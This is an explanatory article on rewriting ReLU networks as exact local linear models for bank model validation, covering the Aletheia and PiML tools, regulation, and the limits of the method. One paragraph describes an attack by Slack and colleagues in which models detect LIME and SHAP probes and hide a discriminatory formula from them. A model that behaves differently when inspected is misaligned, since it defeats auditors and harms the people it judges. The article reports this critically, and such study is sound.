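# Agus Sudjianto and co-authors on reading deep ReLU networks as local linear models

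## Why banks wanted to see inside neural networks

In *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020), Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues showed how to rewrite a trained ReLU network, a very common type of neural network, as a set of linear formulas. Each formula applies to one region of the possible inputs and gives exactly the network's output there. The researchers argued that a bank could then read, test and simplify such a network much as it already did with its regression models, and they built a Python package, Aletheia, for this purpose.

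The first author, Agus Sudjianto, was then head of corporate model risk at Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States. Neural networks often predict well, but a bank that cannot explain how a model makes its predictions has trouble defending it to regulators or to customers whose loan applications were turned down. Sudjianto and his co-authors took on this problem.

### Networks and regressions

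A neural network takes in a list of numbers and returns a number. In a lending model, the inputs might be a borrower's credit score, the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, and the unemployment rate, and the output is the probability of default. The network has one or more hidden layers of units between the input and the output. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and adds another number, called the bias, to get a result z. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, each hidden unit then outputs max(0, z), which is z when z is positive and zero otherwise.

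Suppose a unit receives the inputs 3 and 2, with weights 1 and −2 and a bias of 0.5. The weighted sum plus the bias is z = 3 − 4 + 0.5 = −0.5, and because z is negative, the unit outputs 0. If the first input rises to 4, z becomes 0.5, which the unit passes on unchanged. So the unit is either off and contributes nothing, or on and outputs the weighted sum of its inputs plus the bias.

The outputs of the first hidden layer become the inputs of the second, and so on to the last layer. A network is "deep" if it has several hidden layers. Training starts with random weights and adjusts the weights and biases in small steps, over many passes through past cases, until the network's outputs are close to the known outcomes.

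None of this is beyond school arithmetic, but there is a lot of it. One network in the paper, trained on credit data from the scoring company FICO, has 35 inputs and four hidden layers of 40 units each, for a total of 6,401 weights and biases. A weight in the third layer multiplies the output of a second-layer unit, which combines 40 first-layer outputs, each of which combines the 35 inputs. No loan officer could say whether 0.3 is a sensible value for that weight.

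Linear regression has no hidden layers and predicts a number as a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b. For a yes-or-no outcome such as default, logistic regression computes the same kind of sum, usually written η, and converts it into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−η)). Statisticians call the weights coefficients, and a reader can interpret each one separately. If the coefficient of the credit score is −0.02, each extra point lowers η by 0.02 for every borrower when the other inputs stay the same. Fifty extra points lower η by 1, which multiplies the odds of default by e^(−1), or about 0.37.

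A ReLU network for a yes-or-no outcome ends in a logistic regression. Its final step takes a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs and converts it into a probability with the logistic formula. The coefficients in this step don't help a reader, though, because they apply to the hidden layer's outputs rather than to credit scores and loan sizes.

Two scores measure how well these models predict. For numerical outcomes, such as house prices, the paper uses mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between prediction and outcome. Lower is better, and squaring gives large errors more weight, so errors of 1, 1 and 4 give (1 + 1 + 16)/3 = 6. For yes-or-no outcomes it uses AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If a model predicts default probabilities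 of 0.9 and 0.4 for two borrowers who defaulted, and 0.5 and 0.1 for two who did not, it correctly orders three of the four pairs that match a borrower who defaulted with one who did not, so its AUC is 0.75. AUC depends only on the order, so it would stay at 0.75 if a bank halved every probability, even though the model would then badly understate the risk.

A model can also score well on either measure while getting the direction of some input's effect wrong. Banks, unlike people who only want accurate predictions, care about that error.

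### What a bank has to check

Model validation is how a bank establishes that a model is fit for its job. Sudjianto and Zhang (2024), in *Model Validation Practice in Banking*, divide it into three parts: evaluating the model's conceptual soundness, analysing its outcomes, and monitoring it once it is in use. Mean squared error and AUC are measures used in analysing outcomes. A model is conceptually sound if its data, design and assumptions make sense for its purpose.

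In credit models, much of this concerns the direction and size of effects. A lower credit score must raise the predicted probability of default. In an example from Sudjianto and Zhang, a small change in a customer's income should not change the assessment dramatically unless something else, such as the customer's debts, has also changed. A model that violates these expectations may still have an excellent AUC on past data. But the odd effect could be an accident of that data, and the bank would then find out only after making the loans. Sudjianto and Zhang also want validators to compare a complex model with simpler ones and choose the readable model where it performs about as well.

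In a logistic regression, a bank can check the effect of the credit score by looking at the sign of one coefficient, but the FICO network has no such coefficient. Sudjianto and colleagues describe being unable to evaluate conceptual soundness as a major obstacle to using deep networks in credit risk, and they wrote their home-lending case to show a way around it.

The US guidance behind these checks in 2020 came from two supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which had issued it jointly in April 2011. The Federal Reserve numbered it SR 11-7, and the OCC numbered it 2011-12. A third supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, adopted it in 2017.

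That guidance is no longer in force. On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced it with a new text, which the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes as an update after fifteen years of supervisory experience and advances in modeling. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinds the 2011 document and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models. The new guidance still includes validating conceptual soundness, but the OCC states that the text sets no enforceable standards and that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They excluded generative and agentic AI as too new, but that exclusion does not apply to a network that estimates default risk.

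Sudjianto and colleagues called interpretability "a requirement" in a regulated financial institution. That overstates the model risk guidance as it stands in 2026. A large bank still has reason to want interpretability, because the guidance still lists conceptual soundness among the things to validate, and a validator needs some way to judge it.

### Explaining from outside, or reading the formula

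Banks had ways to explain a neural network before 2020. Most were post-hoc, meaning that an analyst fed inputs to the finished model and used its outputs to build an approximate account of how the two were related. LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and two colleagues published in 2016, makes many slightly altered copies of a single case, collects the model's prediction for each, and fits a small linear model to the results. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, assigns each input a share of the difference between one prediction and the average prediction. That share is the input's average contribution when the inputs enter the calculation in different orders.

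The alternative is intrinsic interpretability, which means a person can read the model's formula as its explanation. Linear and logistic regression have this property, as do generalized additive models, which give each input its own curve and add the curves up.

Sudjianto and colleagues distrust post-hoc methods. They say that these methods often rest on crude assumptions, and that LIME and SHAP give inexact explanations that vary with how the analyst perturbs the inputs. They also cite an attack, published by Dylan Slack and colleagues in 2020, that can hide a model's bias from both methods. The attack works because the artificial cases that LIME and SHAP feed to a model tend to look unlike real ones. Slack's group built models with a detector for such cases. The models applied a discriminatory formula to real people and switched to a harmless one when the detector fired.

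The attack requires a dishonest builder, which a bank validating its own network does not normally face. But it shows that a LIME or SHAP explanation depends partly on how the model responds to invented borrowers, some of whom could not exist, and an honest model can behave strangely there too. The criticism that these explanations are inexact is fair for deep networks, but not for every use of SHAP. In 2020, Lundberg and colleagues published a version that computes SHAP values exactly for models built from decision trees.

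Post-hoc methods work on any model, which Sudjianto and colleagues accept is a serious advantage. Their own method needs the network's weights and biases, and it works only if the hidden units are ReLUs. A bank that buys a scoring model from a vendor may get only predictions, and then it can explain the model only by probing it from outside. Sudjianto and Zhang later included post-hoc methods in their PiML toolbox, whose guide lists LIME and SHAP next to the interpretable models on its opening page, *Introduction*. Unwrapping has a clear advantage when a bank can open a ReLU network, because the linear formulas are exact and the bank doesn't have to check how well they approximate the network.

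Rewriting a ReLU network as local linear models is certain to be faithful, but the result may be far too long for a person to take in, so it is less clear whether the network counts as intrinsically interpretable. Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto had argued in earlier work that a complex model becomes interpretable through practical constraints on its form, such as sparsity (few inputs matter), additivity (effects add up separately) and monotonicity (an effect never reverses direction). Ordinary training imposes none of these on a ReLU network.

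### The authors and their software

Sudjianto and Rahul Singh, both at Wells Fargo, wrote the paper with William Knauth of Carnegie Mellon University and Zebin Yang and Aijun Zhang of the University of Hong Kong. Zhang had moved to Wells Fargo by 2024.

Sudjianto came to banking from engineering. UNC Charlotte's *Agus Sudjianto*, a staff profile, lists him as a product design manager in Ford's powertrain division, then as head of quantitative risk at Bank of America and chief model risk officer at Lloyds Banking Group. He retired from Wells Fargo after more than 11 years, according to UNC Charlotte's *SDS Welcomes Agus Sudjianto as the new Executive in Residence* (2024), and is now executive in residence at the university's School of Data Science. The AI Summit New York's *Agus Sudjianto*, a conference speaker page, also lists him as a senior vice president of the software company H2O.ai,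 which he joined in 2024.

Aletheia takes its name from the Greek word for truth. A user trains a ReLU network with ordinary software, then gives Aletheia the network's weights and biases along with the training data. SelfExplainML's *Aletheia* (2020), the package's introductory documentation, demonstrates the steps on a toy dataset. One function extracts the linear formulas and tabulates them, others draw the regions where each formula applies, and others merge similar formulas and run statistical tests on the result. The package has versions for numerical and yes-or-no outcomes. By April 2021, when the team presented the work at an NVIDIA conference, it covered networks from scikit-learn, TensorFlow/Keras and PyTorch, three of the main Python libraries, according to NVIDIA's *Interpretability for Deep Learning Models* (2021).

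Most of these functions then moved into PiML (Python Interpretable Machine Learning), which Sudjianto, Zhang, Yang and others launched in May 2022. *ReLU Neural Network*, a chapter of the PiML user guide, describes the transfer. PiML offers the ReLU network as one of several interpretable models, and it both trains and unwraps the network. Users can penalize large weights during training, and a stronger penalty tends to leave fewer linear formulas to read.

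MoDeVa has succeeded PiML, whose last listed release dates from March 2024. In a farewell note dated March 30, 2025, on SelfExplainML's *PiML-Toolbox* (2022), Sudjianto directs users to the new product. He promotes boosted trees, mixtures of experts and neural trees, and does not mention ReLU networks. MoDeVa is in active development, and its version 2.1.0 dates from July 2026, but PyPI's *MoDeVa* lists the license as proprietary, with a free tier for developers.

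Aletheia is still available but looks dormant. SelfExplainML's *Self-Explanatory Machine Learning*, the project's GitHub page, still lists it as public. An index that copied the repository's details in April 2024 dated the last change to January 19 of that year. PyPI's *Unwrapping ReLU Networks*, the package's download page, has version 1.3.5 in ready-built files for Python 3.7 to 3.10, but no source files for building it on newer versions. Python 3.11 came out in October 2022, so anyone installing Aletheia from PyPI today needs an older version of Python than that.

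## How a ReLU network becomes an exact set of linear models

Aletheia can rewrite a network exactly because each hidden unit is either on or off. For a given set of on units, each layer only multiplies by constants and adds, so the whole network is a linear formula no matter how many layers it has.

An input's activation pattern shows which hidden units are on and which are off when the network processes that input. Sudjianto and colleagues write it as a string of ones and zeros, with one digit per hidden unit. All the inputs that share a pattern form an activation region, and the formula the network computes there is the region's local linear model.

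### A network small enough to draw

To show how the regions arise, Sudjianto and colleagues use a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which both run from −1 to 1. It has a hidden layer of two units and then one of four. The first-layer units compute these sums, where 0.707 is 1/√2:

z₁ = 0.707·(−x₁ + x₂)

z₂ = 0.707·(x₁ + x₂)

Write h₁ = max(0, z₁) and h₂ = max(0, z₂) for the outputs of these units. The second-layer units then compute:

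u₁ = h₁ + h₂/4 − 0.3

u₂ = h₁/2 + h₂/3 − 0.3

u₃ = h₁/3 + h₂/2 − 0.3

u₄ = h₁/4 + h₂ − 0.3

Unit z₁ is on above the diagonal x₂ = x₁, and unit z₂ is on above the diagonal x₂ = −x₁. The diagonals cut the square of possible inputs into four quadrants. Both units are on in the top quadrant and off in the bottom one. Only z₁ is on in the left quadrant, and only z₂ is on in the right one.

The second layer divides the quadrants into smaller regions. In the right quadrant h₁ is zero, so the four second-layer units depend on h₂ alone. They activate one after another as h₂ passes 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2, which makes five strips. The left quadrant also has five. In the top quadrant h₁ and h₂ both vary, and the four boundaries cross to make 11 pieces, the most that four straight lines can make. In the bottom quadrant h₁ and h₂ are both zero, so every second-layer sum is −0.3 and the quadrant stays a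 single region, bringing the total to 22.

Six units could have 2⁶ = 64 patterns, but 42 of them never occur. In the left quadrant, for example, u₁ is on whenever h₁ is above 0.3, and u₃ turns on only when h₁ passes 0.9, so no input there can turn on u₃ and leave u₁ off.

Every region is a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. A first-layer unit is on when a weighted sum of the inputs is positive, so the inputs that turn it on lie on one side of a straight line, or of a flat plane when there are more than two inputs. Within one first-layer pattern, h₁ and h₂ are linear in the inputs, so the on-off condition of each second-layer unit is also a linear inequality in x₁ and x₂. The same argument applies to any further layers. A region is the set of inputs that satisfy one such inequality for every hidden unit. Each inequality keeps one side of a flat boundary, and the overlap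 of such sides cannot have a dent. So if two borrowers fall in the same region, every borrower on the straight line between them does too.

The boundary of a second-layer unit can bend within the square. Unit u₄ switches along the line x₁ + x₂ = 0.424 in the right quadrant, but along 0.75x₁ + 1.25x₂ = 0.424 in the top one. The two lines meet at the diagonal, where z₁ turns on. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call such boundaries "bent hyperplanes" and show that they bend only where they meet the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer.

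### From a pattern to a formula

In a network with two hidden layers, W₀ is the matrix of first-layer weights, with a row for each unit and a column for each input, and b₀ is the vector of first-layer biases. W₁ and b₁ are the second layer's weights and biases, and w and b are the output weights and bias. For an input x, the first layer's outputs are max(0, W₀x + b₀), where only the max is not linear.

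Now fix an activation pattern. Let D₁ be a matrix with the first layer's ones and zeros down its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying by D₁ keeps the sums of the units that are on and erases the rest, which is exactly what the ReLUs do for every input in the region. D₂ does this for the second layer. Writing h and g for the two layers' outputs, the network becomes:

h = D₁(W₀x + b₀)

g = D₂(W₁h + b₁)

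η = wg + b

Substituting each line into the next gives the local linear model:

η = (w D₂ W₁ D₁ W₀) x + (w D₂ W₁ D₁ b₀ + w D₂ b₁ + b)

The first bracket holds one coefficient for each input, and the second is the intercept. Each extra layer adds another W and another D. The D matrices are constant inside a region and change at its border, so all of the network's nonlinearity comes from these changes.

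Sudjianto and colleagues specify only the hidden layers of the toy network. To get numbers out of it, take four output weights of 1 and an output bias of zero, which are an arbitrary choice and not theirs. Here is an ordinary forward pass, layer by layer, for two inputs:

| Unit | Sum at (0, 1) | Sum at (0.8, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 0.707, on | −0.566, off |
| z₂ | 0.707, on | 0.566, on |
| u₁ | 0.584, on | −0.159, off |
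| u₂ | 0.289, on | −0.111, off |
| u₃ | 0.289, on | −0.017, off |
| u₄ | 0.584, on | 0.266, on |
| Output | 1.746 | 0.266 |

At (0, 1) every unit is on, so D₁ and D₂ set nothing to zero. Adding the four second-layer sums gives 2.083·h₁ + 2.083·h₂ − 1.2. The x₁ terms cancel in h₁ + h₂, leaving 1.414·x₂, so the local linear model is 2.946·x₂ − 1.2. At x₂ = 1 this equals 1.746, which matches the forward pass.

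At (0.8, 0), only z₂ and u₄ are on. The output is h₂ − 0.3, so the local linear model is 0.707·(x₁ + x₂) − 0.3, which equals 0.266 at this point. x₁ has no effect in the first region but as much effect as x₂ in this one, so a zero coefficient in one region is not a reason to drop an input from the model.

The region around (0.8, 0) is the strip where x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.424 and 0.849 and x₂ is no larger than x₁. Three of the six inequalities define this strip, and the other three follow from them. If the inputs change but stay inside the strip, the formula still gives the network's exact output. But if x₁ rises from 0.8 to 0.9, u₃ turns on and the formula becomes 1.061·(x₁ + x₂) − 0.6. The network's output is then 0.355, while the old formula would give 0.336. The gap is small because the output of a ReLU network never jumps. A unit at its switching point outputs zero whether it counts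 as on or off, so neighbouring formulas agree at their shared border and diverge gradually beyond it.

When the outcome is yes or no, η is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". Within a region, η is linear in the inputs, but the probability is not. If the toy network were a classifier, each rise of 0.1 in x₂ near (0, 1) would add 0.295 to the log-odds. Raising x₂ from 0.6 to 0.7 would increase the probability from 64% to 70%, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 would increase the probability from 81% to 85%. A bank therefore can't read a coefficient as a fixed number of percentage points of default risk, even inside one region, just as it can't with an ordinary logistic regression.

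Different regions can also have the same formula. In four of the toy network's regions, one in each quadrant around the centre of the square, all four second-layer units are off and the output is zero. The 22 activation regions therefore have only 19 different formulas. Hanin and Rolnick distinguish the two counts and show that a network usually has nearly as many formulas as activation regions. Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, go further and assume that neighbouring regions never share a slope. They call this assumption mild because it should fail only for exceptional weights. The toy network violates it, and would still do so if all its weights changed slightly.

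### Listing only the regions that the data reach

A network of realistic size has too many regions to list. Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks*, proved that the number of patterns can grow as fast as O(k^(dL)), where k is the width, d is the number of inputs and L is the number of hidden layers. With two inputs and four layers of 40 units, k^(dL) is 40⁸, or about 6.6 trillion.

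That is an upper bound over all possible weights, and ordinary networks have far fewer regions. Hanin and Rolnick found that a network with random starting weights has, on average, at most about Nᵈ/d! regions, where N is the total number of hidden units and d is the number of inputs. This formula does not depend on depth, and for two inputs and 160 units it gives 12,800. They then trained networks on images of handwritten digits and counted the regions in two-dimensional slices of the input space. The count began near N²/2, dipped, recovered, and never grew sharply. It was similar when they trained networks to memorise random data.

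This helps less as inputs are added. For the FICO network, with d = 35 inputs and N = 160 hidden units, Nᵈ/d! is about 10³⁷. The upper bound from Raghu and colleagues, 40¹⁴⁰, is useless here because it is far larger than 2¹⁶⁰, the number of on-off patterns that 160 units allow.

Sudjianto and colleagues consider it unrealistic and unnecessary to examine every possible pattern. Their unwrapping procedure runs each training case through the network, records its pattern, and computes one local linear model for each distinct pattern. There can't be more of these models than training cases, but there can be nearly as many. The FICO network's training set of about 7,900 cases produced 7,423 distinct patterns.

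For a listed region, the formula equals the network's output, up to rounding, at every point in the region, including parts where there are no data. The same formula therefore applies to any new applicant in that region. The list does not cover regions that no training case reached. The network has an exact linear formula in those regions too, and a single forward pass is enough to find it, but nobody who reviewed the list has seen it.

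These unseen regions can be common. Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, trained small networks on several public datasets, held back a fifth of the cases for testing, and compared the regions that the training and test cases reached. One dataset, Spambase, has 4,601 emails with 57 inputs each. Another, on diabetes, has 253,680 health surveys, and they used 16 inputs from each.

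| Dataset | Hidden layers | Regions reached in training | Regions reached in testing | Test regions unseen in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 8 | 195 | 139 | 6 |
| Spambase | 8, 4 | 357 | 207 | 36 |
| Spambase | 16, 8, 4 | 1,981 | 507 | 235 |
| Diabetes | 16, 8, 4 | 1,456 | 1,035 | 77 |

In the largest Spambase network, 46% of the regions that test emails reached were new. Each new region held at least one of the roughly 920 test emails, so at least a quarter of those emails got a formula not on the training list. The diabetes network had the same hidden layers but far more data and fewer inputs, and only 7% of its test regions were new. The problem is much worse with image data. When Barua and colleagues fed the raw pixels of handwritten digits to such networks, nearly every image had a region to itself.

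Barua and colleagues do not need a list, because their method computes the formula for each case as it arrives. A bank could explain a single loan decision in the same way. But a validator who has to approve a model before anyone uses it has a harder task, because the list is missing some of the formulas that will apply to future customers.

*Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Xu, Vaughan and colleagues, 2021), a later paper by a Wells Fargo team that included Sudjianto and Zhang, addresses this gap. Its algorithm starts from one region and flips the inequality of one hidden unit at a time. If some input satisfies the new set of inequalities, there is a neighbouring region across that boundary. The algorithm visits the neighbours, then their neighbours, and stops when it has covered every region in a chosen area, including regions that contain no data. For networks with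 several layers, it applies the same search layer by layer. It found 91 regions in a two-input example with one layer of 20 units, and 41 in another with layers of 10 and 5 units. The computation grows with the number of unit boundaries that cross the chosen area, so the method is better suited to checking a small area, such as the surroundings of a particular applicant, than to surveying all possible borrowers.

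### What was already known

Researchers knew well before 2020 that ReLU networks are piecewise linear. Guido Montúfar and colleagues counted the linear pieces in 2014, and Raghu and colleagues proved that the pieces are convex polytopes, each with its own linear function.

Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) had already derived this formula in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, giving the coefficients and intercept of each region in closed form. They called their method OpenBox. They also proved the polytope result again and covered every piecewise linear activation function, not only the ReLU. Their algorithm is effectively the same as unwrapping. It goes through the training data, stores a linear classifier for each new pattern, and can add more as new cases come in.

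Chu and colleagues tested OpenBox on networks that classified small clothing images as ankle boots or bags, and as coats or pullovers. OpenBox reproduced the networks' predictions exactly. LIME's local models did not, with large errors for coats and pullovers. Chu and colleagues also compared OpenBox's explanation of each image with its explanation of the image's nearest neighbour. The two were identical for about half the images, because both images lay in the same region. They differed to some degree for the rest, so an exact explanation can still change between two similar cases.

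Sudjianto and colleagues cite OpenBox in one sentence, describing it as using activation patterns under another name and interpreting the boundaries of the regions. That understates its contribution, since OpenBox already contained both the closed form and the idea of listing only the regions that hold data. Sudjianto and his co-authors wrote the result as a generalized linear model, a family that includes linear and logistic regression, and so covered numerical outcomes as well as classes. Their larger contribution is the set of tools they built around the list: plots for reading many local linear models together, checks on which models can be trusted, a way of merging them into a few, and software that a bank could use. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, describe the two papers together as exact linear forms of the same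 kind of network.

### Other kinds of network

Villani and McBurney (2023), in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*, extended the derivation to graph, convolutional and recurrent networks. A convolutional network, for instance, slides one small set of weights across an image. This operation can be written as a matrix multiplying one long list of pixels. It is then an ordinary layer in which many weights are equal and many others are zero, so the D matrices work as before.

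Activation patterns stop giving linear models when a network multiplies the outputs of two layers, as in the LSTM, a common recurrent design. The product of two linear formulas is not linear. For example, (2x + 1)(x − 3) = 2x² − 5x − 3. Villani and McBurney show that such a layer still has a fixed formula for each pattern, but the formula has higher-order terms, which make it harder to read than a list of coefficients.

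They also derive exact SHAP values from the local linear model. An input's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. These values are exact only if the case stays in the same region when any combination of its inputs is replaced by their averages, which will often not be true in a network with many small regions.

Monke and colleagues turn the same regions into a decision tree that reproduces the network exactly. Each branching point tests whether one hidden unit is on, and each end point holds a linear formula. The researchers concede that people may find the tree too complex to understand, because every test involves a weighted sum of many inputs. They therefore summarise it with an importance score for each input, but still report trouble scaling the method to image tasks.

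Large language models mostly use smooth activation functions, which don't switch sharply between on and off. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) nevertheless found nearly exact linear formulas for Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and several other models. For a given input text, Golden freezes every nonlinear factor at its value for that text, including the weights that the model's attention mechanism gives to different words. The resulting linear formula reproduces the model's output with a relative error of about one in a million at 32-bit precision.

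This result is much weaker than unwrapping, because the formula holds only for that one text and not for texts close to it. Swish, one of the smooth functions, multiplies its input x by 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a factor that changes continuously with x. At x = 2 the factor is 0.881, and the frozen formula 0.881·x gives the correct output, 1.762. At x = 2.1 the frozen formula gives 1.850, but the true value is 1.871. Golden therefore has to compute a new set of matrices for every text. A ReLU's factor is 1 for every positive input, which is why many cases can share one formula in a ReLU network.

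## What the local models show, and when their coefficients can be trusted

Sudjianto and colleagues describe unwrapping as "a rigorous approach to intrinsic interpretability". They argue that people can read a ReLU network because it is linear in each activation region and people can read linear models. The linearity is a theorem. People can read a bank's logistic regression, but that is one formula supported by thousands of cases, while an unwrapped network can have thousands of formulas, many of them supported by a single case. Whether people can read the network therefore depends on how many formulas they face and whether the coefficients mean what they would mean in a regression.

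### Reading many formulas together

Thousands of formulas are too many to read one at a time, so Aletheia has plots that combine them. One of these, the local linear profile, shows a single input x. For each region it draws the line w·(x − m), where w is the input's coefficient in that region and m is the input's average among the region's training cases.

Sudjianto and colleagues try this on ChirpWave, a simulated dataset with one input and a wavy outcome, sin(2π/(x + 0.2)) plus random noise. Each region is an interval, so the lines lie side by side and show the wave's slope in each interval. CoCircles, also simulated, has two inputs and two classes of points, one forming a ring inside the other. Here the lines overlap and cross. Moving right takes a point on the left edge towards the centre and a point on the right edge away from it, so the same input has opposite effects in different regions.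 The profile shows that the effect varies, but not which other input is involved.

Joint importance reduces each input to one number:

JI(xⱼ) = Σ n·wⱼ² / T

The sum runs over the regions, n is the number of training cases in a region, and wⱼ is the coefficient of xⱼ there. T is the total of these sums for all the inputs and the intercept, so the shares add up to 1. Suppose a network has two regions, with 80 and 20 cases and intercepts of zero. Input x₁ has coefficients of 1 and −2, and x₂ has 0.5 in both regions. The sums are 80 + 80 = 160 for x₁ and 20 + 5 = 25 for x₂, which gives x₁ 86% of the importance. Because the coefficients are squared, the 20 cases where x₁ has a coefficient of −2 count as much toward its sum as the other 80. Squaring also removes the signs, so you can't tell from the score that x₁ has opposite effects in the two regions.

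The score also changes with the units. If x₂ is a loan amount in thousands of dollars and the bank switches to tens of thousands, its coefficients must rise from 0.5 to 5 to keep the predictions the same. Its sum becomes 2,500, and its share rises from 14% to 94%. The definition doesn't rescale the inputs, so a user must first put them on a common scale, for example by dividing each one by its standard deviation. Dividing by the range instead gives more importance to inputs with a few extreme values.

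The parallel coordinate plot keeps the coefficients' signs. Each input has a vertical axis, and each region is a line connecting its coefficients across the axes. Sudjianto and colleagues suggest that an input is important if most of its coefficients are large and have the same sign, and that its effect never reverses if all of them have the same sign. They take large coefficients with mixed signs as evidence of a curved effect or an interaction with other inputs. If nearly all of an input's coefficients are close to zero, they suggest that the user can drop it.

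These rules are sensible if the plot shows every region. But Sudjianto and colleagues remove single-class regions, where all training cases have the same outcome, before drawing the plot. In some of their networks, almost all the regions are single-class.

### Regions with one case

Sudjianto and colleagues trained four networks. The one for BostonHouse, a dataset of house prices, has two hidden layers of 20 units. The other three, including the one for the FICO credit data (FicoHeloc), have four hidden layers of 40 units.

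| Dataset | Training cases | Inputs | Regions | Cases per region | Single-class regions | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChirpWave | 1,600 | 1 | 64 | 25 | not given | MSE 0.0117 |
| CoCircles | 1,600 | 2 | 530 | 3.0 | 84.9% | AUC 0.932 |
| BostonHouse | about 400 | 13 | 155 | 2.6 | 52.9% | MSE 0.0094 |
| FicoHeloc | about 7,900 | 35 | 7,423 | 1.1 | 98.2% | AUC 0.798 |

For BostonHouse, where the outcome is a price, the single-class regions are those with one house. On ChirpWave, the easy case, the network's mean squared error of 0.0117 is close to the best any model could achieve, because the random noise has a variance of 0.01. The network reaches this error with only 64 formulas.

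Aletheia's diagnostic table lists, for each region, the number of training cases, the mean and standard deviation of their outcomes, and the local model's score on those cases and on the whole training set. The largest CoCircles region has 62 cases, 53% of them in one class. Its local model has an AUC of 0.737 on those cases but 0.498 on the whole training set, which is no better than guessing, because a straight line can't separate a ring from the ring around it.

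In FicoHeloc, six of the ten largest regions show the opposite pattern, because their local models do worse on their own cases than on cases from other regions. Sudjianto and colleagues call this "extraordinary extrapolation strength" and point out that these models have similar coefficients. A more ordinary explanation is that borrowers in the same region resemble each other, and similar borrowers are harder to rank than a whole population.

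The bottom of the table is more worrying because about 7,290 of the FicoHeloc regions are single-class, meaning everyone in the region had the same outcome. Each holds at least one borrower, so together they contain at least 92% of the training cases. The parallel coordinate plot for this network shows only the other 130 or so regions.

The data in such a region can't determine its formula. One borrower with 35 inputs gives one equation for 36 unknowns, the 35 coefficients and the intercept. If the right log-odds for this borrower is 1.5, both a formula that relies entirely on the credit score and one that ignores it can produce that value. More borrowers with the same outcome hardly help. If all of them defaulted, any coefficients fit well as long as the intercept is large enough.

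Standard errors, the usual measure of uncertainty in a regression, have the same problem. For numerical outcomes, calculating them requires dividing by n − d − 1, where n is the number of cases and d is the number of inputs. BostonHouse has 13 inputs, so a region needs at least 15 cases. The five largest of the 155 regions have 20, 17, 14, 12 and 12 cases, so only two have enough.

All the FicoHeloc regions share the same weights and biases, though, so the network does not fit each region separately. When an input crosses the boundary of one hidden unit, the local model changes only by a multiple of that unit's linear formula. Cases in nearby regions therefore influence the coefficients in a region with one borrower. This may make those coefficients reasonable, but a reader can't check that from the region's own data.

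Sudjianto and colleagues acknowledge that local reading is suitable only for medium and large regions. They question the reliability of the formulas in small regions and propose skipping these regions or merging them into larger neighbours. Limiting local reading to medium and large regions excludes at least 92% of the FicoHeloc training cases. The theorem guarantees that the network is linear in every region, but unwrapping alone does not make it readable.

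A coefficient from a region with one borrower still describes exactly how the network behaves there. If a higher credit score raises the predicted risk in that region, it will do so for every future applicant who falls in it. An analyst studying borrowers has good reason to leave such regions out of the plot, but a validator checking the network should look at them, because wrong signs are most likely where the data constrain the formula least.

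### How far a formula reaches

FicoHeloc is an extreme case, but larger networks generally divide the data more finely. Barua and colleagues trained three networks to tell standing from walking with six readings from a phone's motion sensors. The training data fell into 66 regions with one hidden layer of 8 units, 116 with layers of 8 and 4, and 1,226 with layers of 16, 8 and 4. The largest region held 12.6% of the test cases in the first network and 3.8% in the last. The added depth, the added units or both could be the cause, since the last network has 28 hidden units and the first has 8.

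The PiML guide recommends penalizing large weights to get fewer formulas. Barua and colleagues found that such penalties do not work reliably, and that one common form, weight decay, sometimes increased the number of regions. Much longer training may help. Patel and Montúfar discuss and replicate experiments in which the number of regions near the training data drops sharply late in training. Sudjianto and colleagues stopped training when the validation score had not improved for 100 passes through the data, so their networks may never have reached that drop.

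In a small region, even a slight change in the inputs can switch the network to a different formula. Barua and colleagues tried to measure how slight, using the Iris data (four measurements for each of 150 flowers). For each flower, they divided the absolute value of each hidden unit's sum z by the length of that unit's weight vector (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) and took the smallest result as the distance to the nearest boundary. The median distance was 0.145 for the network with two hidden layers and 0.109 for the one with three, with inputs measured in standard deviations.

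This calculation is correct only for the first hidden layer. A deeper unit's weights multiply the outputs of the previous layer, so the result is a distance between sets of hidden outputs, not between flowers. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) gives the correct version, which divides z by the length of the unit's gradient. The gradient lists how much z changes with each original input.

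In the toy network from the previous section, the nearest boundary to (0.8, 0) belongs to u₃, where z is −0.017. The weights of u₃, 1/3 and 1/2, have a length of 0.60, so Barua and colleagues' formula gives a distance of 0.029. The gradient with respect to x₁ and x₂ has a length of 0.50, which gives the true distance of 0.034. The error is modest here, but it can be much larger. Multiplying all the first-layer weights by ten and dividing the second-layer weights by ten leaves the network's outputs, regions and true distance unchanged, but their formula then gives 0.29.

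The Iris medians for the deeper networks are therefore not distances in input space, and it isn't clear whether they are too high or too low. The result for the network with one hidden layer is sound. That network had only eight hidden units, yet 73% of the test flowers were within half a standard deviation of a boundary.

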